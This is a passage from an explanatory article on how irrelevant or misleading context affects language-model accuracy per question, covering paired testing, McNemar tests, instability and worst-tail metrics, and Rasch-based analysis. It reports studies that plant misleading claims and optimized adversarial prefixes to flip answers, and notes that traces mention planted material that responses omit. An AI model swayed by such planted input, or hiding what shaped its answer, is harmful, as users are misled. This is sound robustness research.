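# Does Bad Context Impair a Language Model's Reasoning in General or Only on Particular Questions?

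## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions less reliably when the text they receive contains noise, irrelevant material, misleading claims or earlier mistakes. Researchers usually report the damage as a fall in average accuracy over a set of test questions, which leaves open where the damage fell. Suppose that a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and that bad context brings the average down to 72%. At least three different things may have happened:

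- Case A: every question falls from 80% to 72%.
- Case B: ten questions fall to zero, and the other ninety stay at 80%.
- Case C: twenty questions fall to 20%, twenty rise to 100%, and sixty stay at 80%.

The expected number of right answers is 72 each time.

Case A is a general impairment, which lowers the chance of success on all items together. An item is one question or problem in a test set. The drop in percentage points can differ between items, because the same decrease in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) lowers a 50% chance of success much more than a 99% chance.

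Case B is an item-specific failure, in which the model does worse on particular items and answers the rest as before. Case C is two-sided instability, in which the same context makes the model do worse on some items and better on others, so much of the change cancels out in the average. If the gains in case C had matched the losses, the average would have stayed at 80% and the context would have appeared to have no effect. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a test of models that make decisions from images and text, reports a result close to this. Merely reordering the answer options changed 24.19% of the answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, while accuracy fell by a net 0.21%.

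Bad context may also impair one kind of task or one step of the work, which would affect more than a few items but not all of them. If it disturbed only calculation, the model would do worse on every item that involved a sum but not on a question about the date of a treaty. This would look like item-specific failure on a mixed test and like general impairment on a test made up only of arithmetic. To measure the steps separately, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated word problems from diagrams that fix which quantity depends on which. A program could then check whether a model's working used the required quantities and no others, and whether every equation in it was also right. Irrelevant facts lowered both scores in the models they tested, including GPT-4.1.

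### Context, sampling and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as all the tokens available to the model when it produces output: instructions, descriptions of tools, outside documents and the message history. When studying bad context, it helps to exclude the question itself, so that context means everything else the model receives, including its own earlier output.

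A language model's answer depends on all the text in its context because the model is built on the transformer, a design that lets every token influence every other. This makes n² pairs for n tokens, so a question of 100 tokens has 10,000 pairs. Putting 10,000 tokens of other text in front of it raises the number to about 102 million. Training can teach a model to give an irrelevant passage very little weight, but no separate step removes the passage before the model computes its answer.

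The same prompt can also give different answers on different occasions. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them, a procedure called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Even at temperature 0, the output can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell about the physicist Richard Feynman and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his place of birth as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because the server processes many users' requests in batches. The size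 of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and with rounded numbers a different order gives a slightly different sum. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were the same.

An "80% chance" on an item therefore means that a tester who asked it many times would get the right answer about 80% of the time. Some answers can change between runs even when the context stays the same. If a model has an 80% chance on an item and answers it twice, the probability of one right and one wrong answer is 32%. Over 100 such items, about 16 would go from right to wrong between two runs and about 16 from wrong to right. In *CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark on reading views of buildings, the model Terra scored 46 out of 96 in each of two rounds with identical inputs, yet ten answers went from right to wrong and ten the other way. A flip is a change between right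 and wrong on the same item when only the context changes. Anyone who counts flips must first subtract the changes expected with identical context, called the noise floor.

Many current models also write at length before they answer. In this text, called the reasoning trace, the model tries out approaches and checks steps. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Users of its programming interface cannot see these tokens, but the tokens still take up room in the context. A mistake early in the trace stays in the text from which the model computes everything that follows. Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI also keeps traces from earlier turns of a conversation in the context for new questions by default.

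A model's reasoning trace can mention misleading context that its visible response leaves out. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) planted misleading sentences in medical questions. Depending on the model and the kind of sentence, 81 to 98% of the traces mentioned the planted material, compared with 7 to 90% of the responses. A doctor who reads only the response may be unable to tell what influenced the answer.

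### Kinds of bad context

Degraded context is made worse by noise, irrelevant text, needless length or errors, whether or not anyone intended it. Adversarial context is chosen to make the model answer wrongly. Experiments with both use five main kinds of material.

- Unrelated text has no bearing on the item at all. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight letters, before ordinary benchmark questions.
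- Sheer length can do harm even when everything the model needs is present. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's ability to recall information from its context as the context grows. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even added whitespace lowered performance.
- Distractors look relevant but are not needed for the answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire and added a sentence about the age of Claire's father. A distractor can be perfectly true. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave models correct statements about the wrong year, place or person, for example a state's minimum wage in 2016 for a question about 2015. Their six models, all small ones that anyone can download, switched to the wrong answer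 on 29.3% of the questions they had got right unaided.
- Suggested wrong answers put a particular error into the model's input. When Wang and colleagues attached the same wrong value to the right year, place or person, which makes the statement false, the share of switches rose to 75.4%. The suggestion may also come with no evidence: in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) the prompt attributes an answer to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two approaches on the same medical questions. GPT-5.4 chose the planted wrong option 21% of the time after a fabricated clinical claim and 49% of the time after a bare assertion that the option was correct.
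- Earlier mistakes stand in the record from which the model continues. Some are the model's own, and self-conditioning is the name for the rise in errors that they cause. Others come from people. Linzmayer and Elhadad mention diagnostic errors that pass from one clinical note to the next until they read as confirmed history.

These materials differ in how directly they relate to a particular question. A false statement about one state's minimum wage supports one wrong answer to one question, and there is little reason to expect it to spoil a geometry problem, so such an experiment almost guarantees that any failure will be specific to the targeted question. Random letters don't support any answer, so if they do harm, a general impairment would seem the natural guess. Results on single questions are therefore most informative when the added context is unrelated text or the input is long.

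### Why the pattern matters

A company that runs a model over long documents has two easy ways to notice trouble. It can watch the average score, or it can slip in check questions to which it knows the answers. Both can detect a general impairment, because it lowers accuracy on the check questions as well as on the question that matters. If accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, the company would need about 100 check answers before the expected drop equaled two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling a real change from chance.

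The same checks do much worse against an item-specific failure. If ten check questions are drawn at random from the hundred in case B, there is about a one in three chance that none of the ten dead questions will be included. Even a draw that includes a dead question gives no information about the question a user has just asked. The average helps little when such failures are rare. If one question in a hundred falls from 80% to zero, the average drops by 0.8 points, which is less than the ordinary variation between two runs of that size. With two-sided instability, the average may not fall at all. A more useful check in these cases is to ask the same question again with the suspect text changed or removed, but this takes more work and requires someone to suspect the text.

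Zhang and colleagues relate this question to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools. A coding agent may read long source files and logs before it makes a small edit. If irrelevant material in those files changes the model's choice at one step, the agent can take an irreversible action or make an error that affects its later decisions, and an improvement on some other question doesn't make up for that.

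### From GSM-IC to item-level studies

Psychologists found long ago that irrelevant information makes children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. In February 2023 Shi and colleagues reported the same effect in language models. Their dataset, GSM-IC, contains 58,052 variants of 100 fairly easy grade-school arithmetic problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to work step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 variants. It solved only 6% of the problems under every sampled variant. This is a strict measure, since one miss among about forty variants disqualifies a problem, and it shows that few problems were unaffected but not how evenly the loss was spread. The model could still usually reach the right answer, because when the researchers drew 20 answers to each variant instead of one, at least one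 was right in 99.7% of cases. Yang and colleagues later controlled the number of irrelevant facts and the length of the solution, and Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested seven kinds of altered input on 100 grade-school problems. Of her four models, all from 2024 or 2025, only gpt-4o-mini dropped below 80% of its normal accuracy when irrelevant sentences were present, while conflicting instructions pushed all four below that line. Judging by average accuracy on such problems, the weakness found in 2023 had largely disappeared in o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, 20 times with unrelated text and 20 times without. They introduced two measures of the changes on single questions, instability (INS) and worst-tail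 degradation (WTD). Average accuracy mostly moved little, but accuracy on a minority of questions rose or fell sharply, and the questions affected in one model were largely different from those affected in another.

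## Measuring changes on single questions

To learn where a loss of accuracy fell, a tester has to compare each item with itself. In a paired design the model answers the same items with and without the added context, while the instructions, the settings and the wording of the question stay the same. The work has four steps:

1. The tester asks each item several times without the added context, each time in a fresh conversation.
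2. The tester asks it equally often with the context in front of it.
3. The share of right answers in each condition gives the item two success rates.
4. Subtracting the rate without the context from the rate with it gives the per-item change, written Δ.

If a model answers a question correctly in 16 of 20 attempts without the context and in 9 of 20 with it, the rates are 80% and 45%, and Δ is −35 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also took 20 answers per condition, but spread those with context over ten different passages, two answers each. Their four test sets had 1,690 questions in total, so each model produced 67,600 answers. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, drew 30 answers per condition and used much milder contexts. Each was a single neutral sentence on the topic of the question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem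 about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of chance variation. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently on different occasions, and repeated sampling reduces it. Data noise arises because the test might have contained easier or harder questions. Pairing reduces data noise because a question's difficulty affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely removes its effect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant, given one answer per problem and no pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies to one model in two contexts,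 where the gain may well be larger because both sets of answers come from the same model.

### One answer per item

Many experiments collect only one answer per question in each condition. On each question, the model is then right both times, wrong both times, right only without the context, or right only with it. The last two outcomes are the flips.

The usual test for such a table is the one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the flips. If the context made no difference to average accuracy, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. With b flips from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the test statistic is

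(b − c)² / (b + c),

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

When flips are few, a tester can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), the second of two methods fixes 8 of 20 items, breaks 1 and agrees with the first on the other 11. A fair coin tossed nine times has a 3.9% chance of splitting at least as unevenly as 8 to 1. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact calculation because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, its false alarm rate averaged 2%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. They recommend a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the example above, it lowers the probability to 2.1%.

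All versions of the test concern the average. If a context broke 15 items and repaired 15 others, the statistic would be zero. Nor can the table of flips tell a general impairment from an item-specific failure. In cases A, B and C of the opening section, every item starts at 80% and the average with context is 72%. For one answer per item in each condition, the expected table is the same in all three cases:

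| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| Right without context | 57.6 | 22.4 |
| Wrong without context | 14.4 | 5.6 |

The tables are identical because all the items start at the same rate, so the expected number of each kind of flip depends only on the average rate with context. Real test sets mix easy and hard items, so their tables would differ somewhat between the cases, but a single pair of answers would still give very little information about any one item. Even the fall in the average would be hard to detect here, since the statistic for the expected counts is only 1.7 and reaching the usual significance threshold would take about 220 items.

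Some flips occur even when nothing has changed, as in the two rounds of *CrossProjection*. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 5 judged 18 flawed items twice under the same prompt and changed its verdict on seven, four in one direction and three in the other. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 for that split.

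Drawing conclusions about single items from single answers is risky. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested three models on 53 translation puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, first in full and then with one helpful example removed. Results on the individual questions within the puzzles changed significantly for Gemini 3 Flash (McNemar's test, p = 0.002) but not for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers were struck that Gemini's score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after the removal of an example that Gemini had rated essential in a separate prompt. They suggest that the model may have memorized the puzzle in training. Since each model attempted each version only once, ordinary variation between runs might also explain the rise.

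Even if adding text changes a model's answers more often than repeating the question does, the text's meaning may have little to do with it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. This small difference is not good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Similarly, a tester who adds a misleading sentence should also try a harmless one of similar length, and attribute to the misleading content only the damage beyond what the harmless sentence causes.

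### INS and WTD

With a success rate for every item in both conditions, a tester can summarize the per-item changes in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues define two summaries. Instability (INS) is the average size of the change when its sign is dropped. For n items,

INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n.

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the worst-hit items. The tester sorts the items so that the largest loss comes first, keeps the first m of them, and computes

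WTD = −(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m.

The minus sign turns losses into positive numbers. The researchers set m at 10% of the items, rounded up. For the three cases, in percentage points:

| | Average change | INS | WTD at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: every item falls from 80% to 72% | −8 | 8 | 8 |
| Case B: ten items fall to zero | −8 | 8 | 80 |
| Case C: twenty items fall to 20%, twenty rise to 100% | −8 | 16 | 60 |

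In case C, the twenty losses of 60 points and the twenty gains of 20 points add up to 1,600 points of change over 100 items, which gives an INS of 16. When INS is well above the size of the average change, gains and losses have partly canceled. Cases A and B, where all the changes are losses, have the same INS, and only WTD distinguishes them.

The choice of 10% matters. Suppose that one item out of 100 falls from 80% to zero and the rest don't change. Of the worst ten items, one lost 80 points and nine lost nothing, so WTD is 8 points, the same as in case A. INS differs between the two cases, at 0.8 points here and 8 in case A. To detect very rare failures, a tester would have to use a smaller share of the items, and would need more items overall for that share to contain enough of them.

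### The noise floor

The values in the table assume that the true success rates are known. In practice, each rate is estimated from a limited number of answers, and estimation errors add apparent damage to both measures. This happens with INS because it ignores the sign of each change, so chance gains on some items can't cancel chance losses on others. It happens with WTD because it selects the items with the largest apparent losses.

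If an item has a true success rate of 50% in both conditions and the model answers it 20 times in each, one run might give 11 right answers and the other 8, an apparent change of 15 points. On average, the apparent change is about 12.5 points in size, even though the context has no effect. The figure is about 10 points for an item at 80%, about 5 for an item at 95%, and zero for an item that the model always or never gets right. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so reducing it from 12.5 points to 1.25 would take 2,000 answers per condition.

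In the running example, where all 100 items are at 80%, a context with no effect would produce an INS of about 10 points and a WTD of about 22. That INS is larger than the true INS in cases A and B.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap, which simulates new experiments by resampling the collected answers. For each item, they draw one set of answers at random with replacement from the 20 given without context to simulate a baseline, then draw a second set the same way to simulate a run with context. Both sets come from the same 20 answers, so any difference between them is due to chance. They compute INS and WTD for the simulated experiment, repeat the procedure 1,000 times, and subtract the average results from the values they measured.

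The corrected figures are better than the raw ones, but, as the researchers point out, they aren't estimates of the true values. Chance variation can cancel a real change instead of adding to it. If an item really loses 8 points but gains 8 by luck, it contributes nothing to the measured INS, yet the correction still subtracts a full share of noise for it. With 20 answers per condition, the measured INS would average about 13 points in case A and 17 in case B. Subtracting the floor of 10 leaves 3 and 7, although the true value is 8 in both. The method therefore understates small losses spread over many items, which is the pattern expected from a general impairment.

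### Selecting and measuring on different answers

WTD is also subject to regression to the mean. Some of the items with the largest measured losses are ones the context really harms, while others are there because the model happened to do badly with the context or well without it. If the model answered the same items again, this luck would not repeat, and their average loss would shrink. A tester who uses the same set of answers to choose the worst items and to measure their loss therefore counts luck as damage.

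To correct for luck in selecting items, Zhang and colleagues randomly divide each item's answers into two halves, each containing answers with and without context. They choose the worst 10% of items on the first half and measure their loss on the second, then swap the halves and average the results over 200 random splits. The luck that led to an item's selection doesn't affect its answers in the other half, so the measured loss is on average the true loss of the selected items.

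The next table gives approximate expected values of WTD for the three cases with 20 answers per condition.

| | True WTD | Measured on the same answers | After subtracting the noise floor | Split samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 8 | 31 | 9 | 8 |
| Case B | 80 | 80 | 58 | 80 |
| Case C | 60 | 70 | 48 | 60 |

In case A the uncorrected WTD is nearly four times too high, so a uniform loss would look like severe damage to a few items. Subtracting the noise floor corrects this, but in case B it makes a correct figure much too low, because the ten ruined items stand out so clearly that chance doesn't affect which items are selected. Split samples work in all three cases. When real losses differ only moderately between items, however, they can give too low a result, because a ranking based on half the answers is less reliable and may not pick out the true worst items. Real data usually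 lie between these extremes. For GPT-5.4 on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues measured a WTD of 36.8 points. Subtracting the noise floor reduced it to 26.2, while split samples gave 29.0.

Testers don't need to sample answers if they can read the model's probabilities directly, as they can with downloadable models on multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues did this for several small models, using the probability of the correct option as the success rate. This removes sampling noise, but the method only covers models that answer immediately, without first writing out their reasoning.

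### Whether the same items fail again

A large WTD from split samples is evidence that some items lose more than others, but it does not show whether the weakness comes from the item, the model or the particular text in front of the question. Two further comparisons, both based on the per-item changes, address this.

The tester should first check that the list can be reproduced under identical conditions. This can be measured by split-half reliability, the correlation between the changes in one half of the answers and those in the other half. In case A it would be about zero, because every item has the same true change and the measured differences between items are all noise. With 20 answers per condition, it would be about 0.65 in case B and 0.7 in case C. A split-half reliability near zero therefore means the data contain no sign of item-specific damage, however large the raw WTD is.

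The first comparison keeps the model and changes the context, for example from random letters to web pages. The second gives two models the same context. In each, the tester can correlate the two lists of changes or count how many of the worst items appear on both. For two unrelated lists that each contain a tenth of the items, only about 5% of the items on either list would be on both. The results can combine in four ways:

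| | Different models fail on the same items | Different models fail on different items |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts hit the same items | The items are fragile in themselves, perhaps because they are ambiguous or need long calculations. One list of them would serve for every model and context. | Each model has its own weak items. A list made with one context would help to predict trouble with another, but only for that model. |
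| Different contexts hit different items | The damage depends on how the text relates to the question, as with a false statement that supports one particular wrong answer. | The damage depends on the exact combination of model, text and question, and only a test of that combination can reveal it. |

Intermediate results are likely. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would mean that the lists are related but that one predicts the other poorly.

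Sampling noise usually pulls these correlations toward zero. If each list has a reliability of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would appear as about 0.22. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to argue that noise alone can't explain why they found almost no correlation between models. Noise can also inflate a correlation when a tester compares two contexts on one model and subtracts the same baseline answers from both. An item whose baseline score was high by chance then appears to lose accuracy under both contexts. Even if neither context had any effect, the two lists would show a correlation of about 0.5. Using separate baseline answers for each context removes this error.

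### What the measures leave out

An item that the model never gets right can't get worse, so a low INS or WTD may only reflect low ability. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 3.8% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, correctly without added context, so its average loss could not have exceeded 3.8 points, and its INS of 1.0 point is poor evidence of robustness. WTD has the same problem. If a model can answer only four items out of 100 but always gets those four right, a context that makes it fail all four produces a WTD of 40 points, half the figure for case B, even though the model has lost everything it could lose. Similarly, an item that the model always gets right can't improve. Reports should therefore give the baseline accuracy alongside both measures, and a comparison between models is fairest on items that all of them sometimes get right.

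Success rates also don't register a change from one wrong answer to another. Wu and colleagues compare the distribution of answers with and without their neutral sentences, whether or not the answers are right. Their score is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It can be used to detect changes in the model's behavior on questions where accuracy stays at zero. The score also carries information about accuracy. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, a correct answer had a higher score than an incorrect one about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. The figure was 86% when the score was simply the agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question.

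Averaging over contexts can also hide the effects of individual passages. Suppose a model answers a question twice with each of ten passages. If five passages lower its accuracy and five raise it, the average may show no change, and two answers are far too few to measure the effect of any single passage. INS computed this way measures the effect of a type of context. Measuring how one document affects one question requires many answers with that document in place.

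Finally, INS and WTD are in percentage points, and a general impairment can lower the scores on some items by more points than on others. On a mix of easy and hard items, it can therefore produce a WTD well above the average loss, even with perfect measurement.

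## How a uniform loss can look selective

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test answers that lets a tester calculate how a general impairment spreads over easy and hard questions. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The log-odds of a right answer equal the difference:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b,

where p is the chance of success. A language model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Only the difference counts, so lowering the ability by one unit has the same effect as raising every difficulty by one unit.

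In these terms a general impairment is a common shift. The added context lowers θ by some amount s, and the log-odds of success fall by s on every item. For a shift of one unit:

| Success rate without context | Odds without context | Odds with context | Success rate with context | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% | 23 |
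| 5% | 0.053 to 1 | 0.019 to 1 | 2% | 3 |

The cause is the same in each row, yet the borderline item loses about seven times as many points as the other two. For a small shift s, the loss is roughly s × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%.

Suppose a model answers 80 of a test's items correctly 98% of the time, ten 50% of the time and ten 5% of the time. A common shift of one unit lowers its average accuracy from 83.9% to 78.7%, a loss of 5.2 points. The model now fails each of the 80 easy items about 5 times in 100 instead of 2. WTD, the average loss among the worst-hit tenth of the items, is 23 points. A tester who saw only WTD and the average loss might well conclude that the context had damaged a few particular questions.

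The damage looks even more selective if the model always gives its most likely answer. With two answer options, a one-unit shift turns every item that started between 50% and 73% from right to wrong and changes no other answer. This is the pattern of case B in the opening section, though the cause acted equally on all the items.

Long answers can also make a uniform loss look selective. If a solution takes 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and every step must be right, the model succeeds 67% of the time. If bad context lowers the log-odds of success on every step by one unit, that falls to 34%, while a one-step question that started at 98% loses only 3 points. On a test with both long and one-step problems, the context would seem to harm only the long ones.

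### Exceptions to the common shift

Specialists in educational testing have a name for an item that becomes harder or easier under some condition by more than the overall change explains: differential item functioning, or DIF. A tester can add it to the Rasch model as a separate term δ for each item. The log-odds with the added context are then

θ − s − b + δ.

If δ is zero for every item, the context has caused only a common shift. A negative δ means the context did more harm than average on that item, and a positive δ means it did less harm than average or even helped.

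The data alone can't separate the overall drop, s, from the item-specific shifts, δ. If the log-odds fall by one unit on every item, the tester could set s to 1 and every δ to zero, or s to zero and every δ to −1. The usual solution is to choose some anchor items, assume that their average δ is zero, and use them to estimate s. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) did this for translated tests, using answers from about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Its anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. After adjustment for each language's overall difficulty, an average of 48.3% of the arithmetic problems in MGSM and 31.8% of the exam questions in Global MMLU differed significantly from the English version. These percentages are weak evidence about added context, because translation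 rewrites the question itself, but they show that a large overall effect and many item-specific effects can occur together.

A second method is to estimate the common shift on some items and check whether it predicts the change on others. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study improvement in language models. A Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduced most of the apparent concentration of recent gains on hard tasks, because success rates on easy tasks were already near 100% and had little room to rise. The study then estimated the ability of 66 models from easy and medium programming problems and predicted their results on 350 hard ones. Models released after September 2024 beat the prediction by about 0.40 log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%, so a smaller part of the apparently selective gain did not come from a uniform rise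 in ability. The same procedure would work for a loss caused by bad context.

The Rasch model also assumes that a change in ability shifts the log-odds of a correct answer equally on every item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-parameter version that multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a positive number, called discrimination, which varies from item to item. A drop in ability then lowers the log-odds more on some items than on others, which can look like DIF. When Meng and colleagues tried to estimate discrimination and DIF together, the results were unstable, and the estimated effect on hard items changed sign depending on where the calculation started. They therefore fixed discrimination at several plausible values and reported the result for each.

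If the only effect of a context is a common shift, three things should follow:

- No item should improve by more than sampling noise explains. This prediction also holds in the two-parameter version.
- The items should keep their order. If the model does better on one item than on another without the context, it should also do better on it with the context. Unequal discrimination can break this rule.
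- Different contexts should hit the same borderline items. A more harmful context should add items to the list of failures and leave the earlier ones on it.

If failure is item-specific, there can be exceptions to all three, but detecting them takes many answers. For an item the model gets right about 50% of the time, with 20 answers per condition, the standard error of the change in log-odds is about 0.6, so only changes well above one unit can be distinguished from noise. If the model gets an item right 98% of the time, it will usually answer all 20 correctly, which gives no finite estimate of the item's log-odds.

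### Why small margins flip first

The margin is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. When the scores are log-probabilities and the question has two options, the margin equals the log-odds in the Rasch model.

A model that always picks the highest-scoring option changes its answer only if another option gains on the top score by more than the gap between them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives this condition for rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, and it also applies to changes caused by context. Answers that lead by a small gap should therefore change first.

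In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed apostrophes and accents from French test questions or added typing errors. These edits change the question itself, so they are closely related to bad context but not the same. Six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered 3,360 questions in three versions. Even the most heavily edited version lowered their average accuracy by only 0.63 to 1.79 points. The researchers sorted the answers that had been right on the original question by the gap between the two most likely options. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest gaps changed most often.

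This result fits a common shift, but it would also occur without one. Suppose a context raises the log-odds of a correct answer by one unit on half the items and lowers them by one unit on the other half. Items at 50% would move to 73% or 27%, while items at 98% would move only to 99% or 95%. The borderline items would again change most, even though the context caused no general impairment. Zhang and colleagues found that, with unrelated text as context, a question's uncertainty predicted the size of the change but not its direction. Finding that answers flip mostly at small margins is therefore weak evidence about the cause. A tester also needs to count how many wrong answers became right.

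A formula can correctly predict which answers flip and still be wrong about how the scores moved. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) tested an extreme form of adversarial context by putting a short sequence of vectors, rather than readable text, before each logic problem and optimizing the vectors to push the model toward a chosen wrong answer. Under new wordings and prompts, these prefixes reversed 72 to 90% of the targeted right answers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For both Qwen models tested, simple formulas based on the original margin often predicted which answers would flip but generally failed to predict the new margins.

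### Uniform changes that help some items

A context can also affect every question in the same way and still improve the model's answers to some of them. For example, if added text makes the model lean toward "No" by the same amount on every question, the model will do worse where the right answer is "Yes" and better where it is "No". Added text can also shrink all the margins toward zero, which makes confident right answers less secure and confident wrong answers easier to overturn. The next table compares these changes on questions with two options.

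| Change in log-odds | Item at 98% | Item at 50% | Item at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift of −1 | 95% | 27% | 2% |
| Lean of 1 toward "No", right answer "Yes" | 95% | 27% | 2% |
| Lean of 1 toward "No", right answer "No" | 99% | 73% | 13% |
| All margins shrink to 55% of their size | 89% | 50% | 17% |

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found both kinds of change in four small models that answer questions about images: LLaVA-1.5-7B, two Qwen2-VL models and InternVL3-8B. Each question asked for a yes or no, and the researchers added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. They defined the margin as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" and compared its values with and without the sentence. A straight line described the relationship well:

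new margin ≈ a × old margin + b.

A pure common lean would give a slope a of 1. For LLaVA on POPE, a test in which the model says whether an object is in a picture, the slope was 0.55 and the constant b was −1.05, so the margins both shrank and moved toward "No". The model would change its answer from "Yes" to "No" wherever its original margin was between 0 and 1.9 (a probability of "Yes" between 50% and 87%).

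In some cases, accuracy fell sharply on some questions and rose on others. When a line in the prompt described the sentence as "possibly related" to the image, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the MME test fell from 87.6% to 60.1%. On questions whose right answer was "Yes", it fell from 90.6% to 21.1%. Since the test has equal numbers of both answers, accuracy on the "No" questions must have risen from about 85% to 99%. Much of this change comes from a general lean toward answering "No", even though accuracy alone makes it look as if the context hurts half the questions and helps the other half.

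If one formula describes the damage, reversing the formula should undo it. The researchers estimated a and b for LLaVA on some POPE questions and used them to correct the margins on others. The unrelated text had reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 78.0%, and the correction raised it to 84.6%. The share of answers that differed from the originals fell from 16.6% to 6.1%. Most of the flips therefore came from a change common to all the questions, while the rest depended on the question or on the particular sentence. All four models are small by current standards and answered in a word or phrase, so the share of flips caused by the common change may be different in a model that writes out its reasoning.

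A tester can check whether a model favors one answer option by grouping the items by correct answer before comparing scores. Luo and colleagues describe two versions of the model Mistral 7B that differed by only 17 right answers on 5,761 questions. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, one version scored about 30 points higher where the right option was A, and the other about 35 points higher where it was C. A change in context could produce the same kind of difference within a single model.

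### Six rewrites of the same question

A tester can alter the same question in several ways to tell whether a model's failure comes from the question or its wording. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used 500 exam questions from MMLU and six published rewrites of each. Some rewrites changed the grammar, for example by splitting a sentence into the form "It was X that …", and others added misleading detail. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, and Gemma 4 31B answered by choosing an option letter. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly in their original form and tried to predict which rewrites would make it fail.

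They used three measurements:

- The clean margin is the model's margin on the original question.
- The displacement is a measure of how much the rewrite changes the model's internal state. At each layer, or stage of its computation, the model represents the text as long lists of numbers. The displacement is the distance between the lists for the original and the rewritten question at the last token of the prompt.
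- The growth is the displacement a few layers later divided by the earlier displacement. The researchers measured it from layer 52 to layer 54 of 64 in Qwen, and from layer 38 to layer 45 of 60 in Gemma.

The researchers combined the three into a risk of failure with a logistic formula, then tested it on questions and a kind of rewrite they had not used to fit it. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

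| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in original form | 399 | 428 |
| Rewrites of these questions | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Rewrites answered wrong | 193 | 185 |
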